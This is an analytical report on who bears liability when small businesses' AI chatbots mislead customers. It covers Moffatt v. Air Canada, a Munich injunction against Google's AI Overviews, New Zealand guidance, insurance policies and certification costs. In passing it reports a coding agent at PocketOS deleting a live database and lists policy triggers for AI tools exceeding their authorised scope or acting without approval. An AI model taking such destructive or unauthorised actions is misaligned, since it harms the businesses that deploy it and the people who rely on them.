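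In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". It found that Moffatt had established all five elements of negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it had been careless, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and the reliance caused a loss. Another page of the website had the correct information, but this didn't excuse the airline, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.

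The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (Two slips in the decision's arithmetic seem to make the damages C$20 too low. The tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, but the decision uses C$1,630.36, and it adds up the reduced price of the outbound flight to C$474.23 instead of C$464.23.)

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is famous but carries little formal weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other lawyers, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The case also left a possible defence untested, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) think South African courts could well reason the same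 way, but they knew of no reported South African case about a chatbot.

### The Munich ruling and the New Zealand guidance

A bot can also harm someone who has never used it. In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, described a Munich publisher as known for dubious practices such as subscription traps. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court, issued an interim injunction that barred Google from repeating most of the claims. The court awarded no damages, but each breach of the injunction can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

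The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have checked the summaries against those pages. If Google weren't liable, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since the linked sites had never made the claims. Google argued that readers could check the links, but that argument failed, much as a similar one had for Air Canada.

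Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and no appeal decision seems to have come out by early December. Other German courts may rule differently in such cases. The Regional Court of Berlin II ruled on AI search days later, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), and the law firm SKW Schwarz says the two courts took different approaches.

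It is unclear how the Munich reasoning applies to the bicycle shop. The court held Google responsible partly because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. For a shop's bot, that argument suggests the chatbot builder or the model provider is responsible, whereas *Moffatt* suggests it is the business whose website the bot is on.

New Zealand's Commerce Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, was clearer in guidance published on 18 November 2026. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) gives an example very close to the shop's fault, in which a business can be responsible if its chatbot promises a refund policy that it doesn't offer, even if it bought the chatbot from someone else. The guidance creates no new law. Under the Fair Trading Act, the maximum penalty is NZ$600,000 for a business and NZ$200,000 for an individual,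 and each breach can bring a separate penalty. The maximums are higher for price-fixing and other anti-competitive conduct under the Commerce Act. A business can face a penalty of up to the greatest of NZ$10 million, three times the gain or 10% of turnover.

The Commission recommends that businesses:

- know where they use AI;
- review AI-written content before publishing it;
- regularly test chatbots and other tools that customers use;
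- keep records that support their claims to consumers;
- train staff on their legal obligations.

Reviewing a chatbot's live answers before customers see them would make it as slow as email, so a shop depends mainly on testing. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand warns businesses AI won't shift legal risk*, reads the guidance as meaning that the Commission expects businesses to record their AI deployments, which would amount to a small inventory.

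### Does the threat of a claim make small operators careful?

Moffatt's claim succeeded partly because Moffatt had saved a screenshot. The decision still came 15 months after the flights, and the tribunal refunded the C$125 fee but paid nothing for Moffatt's time. Many people would have given up or accepted the airline's C$200 coupon.

Liability can make an operator careful only if the victim notices the harm, can prove its cause and finds a claim worthwhile, and if the operator can pay. Which of these conditions fail depends on the deployment. The clinic in the table is invented.

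| Condition | Bicycle shop promises sixty days | Recruiter's screener wrongly rejects an applicant | Small clinic's bot gives a wrong dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The victim notices | Only if they try to return the bicycle | Rarely | Usually, but may blame the illness |
| The victim can prove the cause | With a screenshot or log | Only with the recruiter's records | With a log and medical evidence |
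| A claim is worthwhile | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| The operator can pay | Yes | Probably | Perhaps not without insurance |

For small losses, the first three conditions matter most:

expected payments = failures × share noticed × share traced to the bot × share with proof × share that lead to a claim × average payment

The shop's faulty bot fails 18 times a year. Under the earlier assumptions about unrecorded failures, the customer notices the error, blames the bot and has proof in 5% of cases. If one in ten of those customers makes a claim and wins $1,000, the shop pays an average of $90 a year for $18,000 of harm. An owner who doesn't know whether the bot is one of the 2% that are faulty would expect to pay $1.80 a year. Automated testing every three months costs about $13, so the threat of claims alone wouldn't justify even that. If operators bear a fifth of the harm, as assumed earlier,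 nearly all of their share must come from voluntary refunds and lost business.

Large losses are easier to claim for, but they can exceed what a small firm owns. If the clinic is a limited company with $20,000 in assets and its bot causes a $1 million injury, the company can lose only $20,000, so its owner has a financial reason to prevent only 2% of the damage.

Fines can work where private claims don't, because a regulator can act without waiting for each victim to sue. Suppose a regulator fined some of the faulty shops $20,000 each, and testing every three months would have found all their faults. The $13 would be worth paying if a faulty shop had at least a 3.25% chance of a fine each year, which is a lot of enforcement for faults this small. The Commission does pursue misleading conduct in general. In August a New Zealand court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay NZ$1,104,000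 for conduct that included undisclosed reviews by its own staff, though no AI was involved.

Cheap testing could also make negligence easier to prove. American courts sometimes use a rule proposed by the judge Learned Hand in 1947, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The average shop in the example pool is expected to cause $360 of harm a year. A $400 review that prevents half of that harm saves only $180, so the rule doesn't require it. But the rule does require a $13 set of tests if it prevents just 4% of the harm. A court that reasoned this way could find an owner negligent for never testing a bot, even though it would have excused the same owner before such tests existed.

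### How contracts divide the risk

The shop's customer has no contract with the chatbot builder and will normally claim from the shop. The builder's terms determine whether the shop can then recover the money from the builder. Standard software terms often disclaim accuracy, make the business customer responsible for how it uses the product, and limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. Model providers' terms with builders are often similar. Some providers promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers, but that promise doesn't extend to claims about a chatbot misstating the returns policy.

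Suppose each shop pays the builder $30 a month and the builder's liability to each shop is capped at a year's fees, or $360. The faulty retail template causes $2.16 million of harm a year across 120 shops. If every shop claimed the maximum, the builder would pay $43,200, even though it wrote the sentence about sixty days and could correct it for everyone in minutes.

It would make more sense for each party to bear the risks it can prevent more cheaply than the others can, an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. The builder would be liable for its templates and default permissions, the shop for its own files, and the model provider for known faults it failed to disclose when it changed the model. A single shop could not negotiate this alone, but a trade association might negotiate it for its members, or a legislature could require it.

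Some laws limit what a business can settle by contract. New Zealand's *Fair Trading Act 1986* generally prohibits contracting out of its provisions, with an exception for parties in trade. A shop there can't use its website terms to escape the Act when it deals with an ordinary customer, but the shop and the builder may have more freedom to divide the cost between themselves.

### How an insurer could pool oversight

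An insurer that covers thousands of shops sees claims that no single owner would connect. If ten of them involve the same booking template, the insurer can charge its users more or refuse cover until the builder repairs it. It can also require a test, a spending cap or an access key that can't delete anything. The basic price of cover is

premium = chance of a claim × average payment + running costs and profit

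For false promises about returns, the first part is the $1.80 calculated above, which is too little to be worth insuring. Insurance makes more sense for rare, large claims. Suppose a shop's bot also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, for example by giving bad advice about brakes. This adds $100 to the insurer's expected payments, bringing them to $101.80 a year. The insurer would then gain from $13 of testing if the tests prevented about 13% of those payments.

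But an insurer saves money only by preventing claims. In this example, false promises about returns cause an average of $360 of harm per shop, more than three times as much as bad brake advice. An insurer would still concentrate on the brake advice, because most customers who lose money over a return never file a claim. Insurance therefore doesn't correct the weaknesses of liability when losses are small.

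A shared model can also cause many claims at once. Insurers rely on claims being spread out, as house fires usually are. If all 10,000 shops used the same model and a bad update led to a $5,000 claim at each, the insurer would owe $50 million at once, after collecting roughly $1 million in premiums that year.

### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Some insurers have excluded AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If its insurer adopts one, a shop could lose its cover for generative AI at renewal without noticing.

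As the exclusions spread, other companies began selling cover for losses outside standard policies. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes one such policy, from the insurer Cowbell, which starts on 1 January 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists events that trigger it, including an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate output.

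The policy may pay to investigate and contain an incident, correct wrong output and notify the people who received it. It may also cover money lost through unapproved transactions, and usage charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop or through stolen credentials. A failure like the one at PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the live database, seems to fit this coverage well.

The bicycle shop's fault fits this coverage less well. Cowbell might pay for emailing customers the correct returns policy. But the customer claims listed by Insurance Journal involve discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. The list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include purely financial losses like Moffatt's. Even if such losses were covered, a deductible could easily exceed the C$812 in that case. Insurance Journal gives no price and mentions no required tests.

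Bacudo (2026) adds in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that wholesale brokers will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. State regulators generally don't approve the prices and wording of such policies, and state guarantee funds usually don't pay claims if the insurer fails. A small buyer therefore needs a broker who will read the terms closely.

Armilla, a Canadian company, tied cover more directly to testing. In 2025 it began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses the customer's model, and the policy pays out if the model later performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. That gives the insurer a measurable standard, but a chatbot that had been wrong about returns since its first day might never fall below it.

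For low-traffic deployments, a group policy bought by the chatbot builder looks more practical than thousands of separate policies. The insurer would have one customer to assess and could require tests of every template. The builder could add the premium to its monthly fee.

### What certification checks and what it costs

A certificate shows customers and insurers that an independent party has checked something, though not necessarily a bot's answers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it handles problems. A firm could meet the standard while one of its bots gives customers wrong answers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is unrelated to the American insurance body with the same initials. Its certificates normally last three years, with a lighter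 audit each year.

AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is closer to product testing. It covers AI agents and combines a yearly certificate with technical tests at least every three months. The company also arranges insurance, which gives it a reason to care whether the tests predict claims, but it also has an incentive to sell certificates.

Auditors usually quote a price for each customer. If the smallest audit took three days at an assumed $1,200 a day, it would cost $3,600. For an average deployment in the pool, a check as good as a full review is worth $180, a twentieth of that. The recruiter with 2,000 applicants a year might be able to afford the audit, at $1.80 per applicant, but the bicycle shop could not justify it.

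Certifying the platform costs far less per shop than certifying each shop separately. Even a $50,000 yearly audit of the chatbot builder would come to $5 for each of 10,000 deployments. The certifier could run automated tests on the templates, check the default permissions and try the off switch. It could also visit a random sample of shops, because certifying a template doesn't check the price list an owner pastes into it. The certificate should state which model and template versions it covers. If a version changes, its certification should lapse until the certifier reruns the tests.

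Experience with older certificates is mixed. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. But the British government reports 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate that costs the smallest firms a few hundred pounds a year. Careful firms may be more likely to apply, so the figure doesn't show how many claims the controls prevented.

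No published study appears to compare incident rates at similar AI deployments with and without insurance, or with and without a certificate. An insurer could run a trial by requiring tests from a randomly chosen half of its customers, but claims would be too rare to show the effect quickly. On the assumptions above, the whole pool would produce about 18 small claims a year, nine in each half. If testing halved the claims in one group, the difference would be nine against four or five, which could easily arise by chance. Monitoring both groups for the faults themselves would give an answer much sooner.
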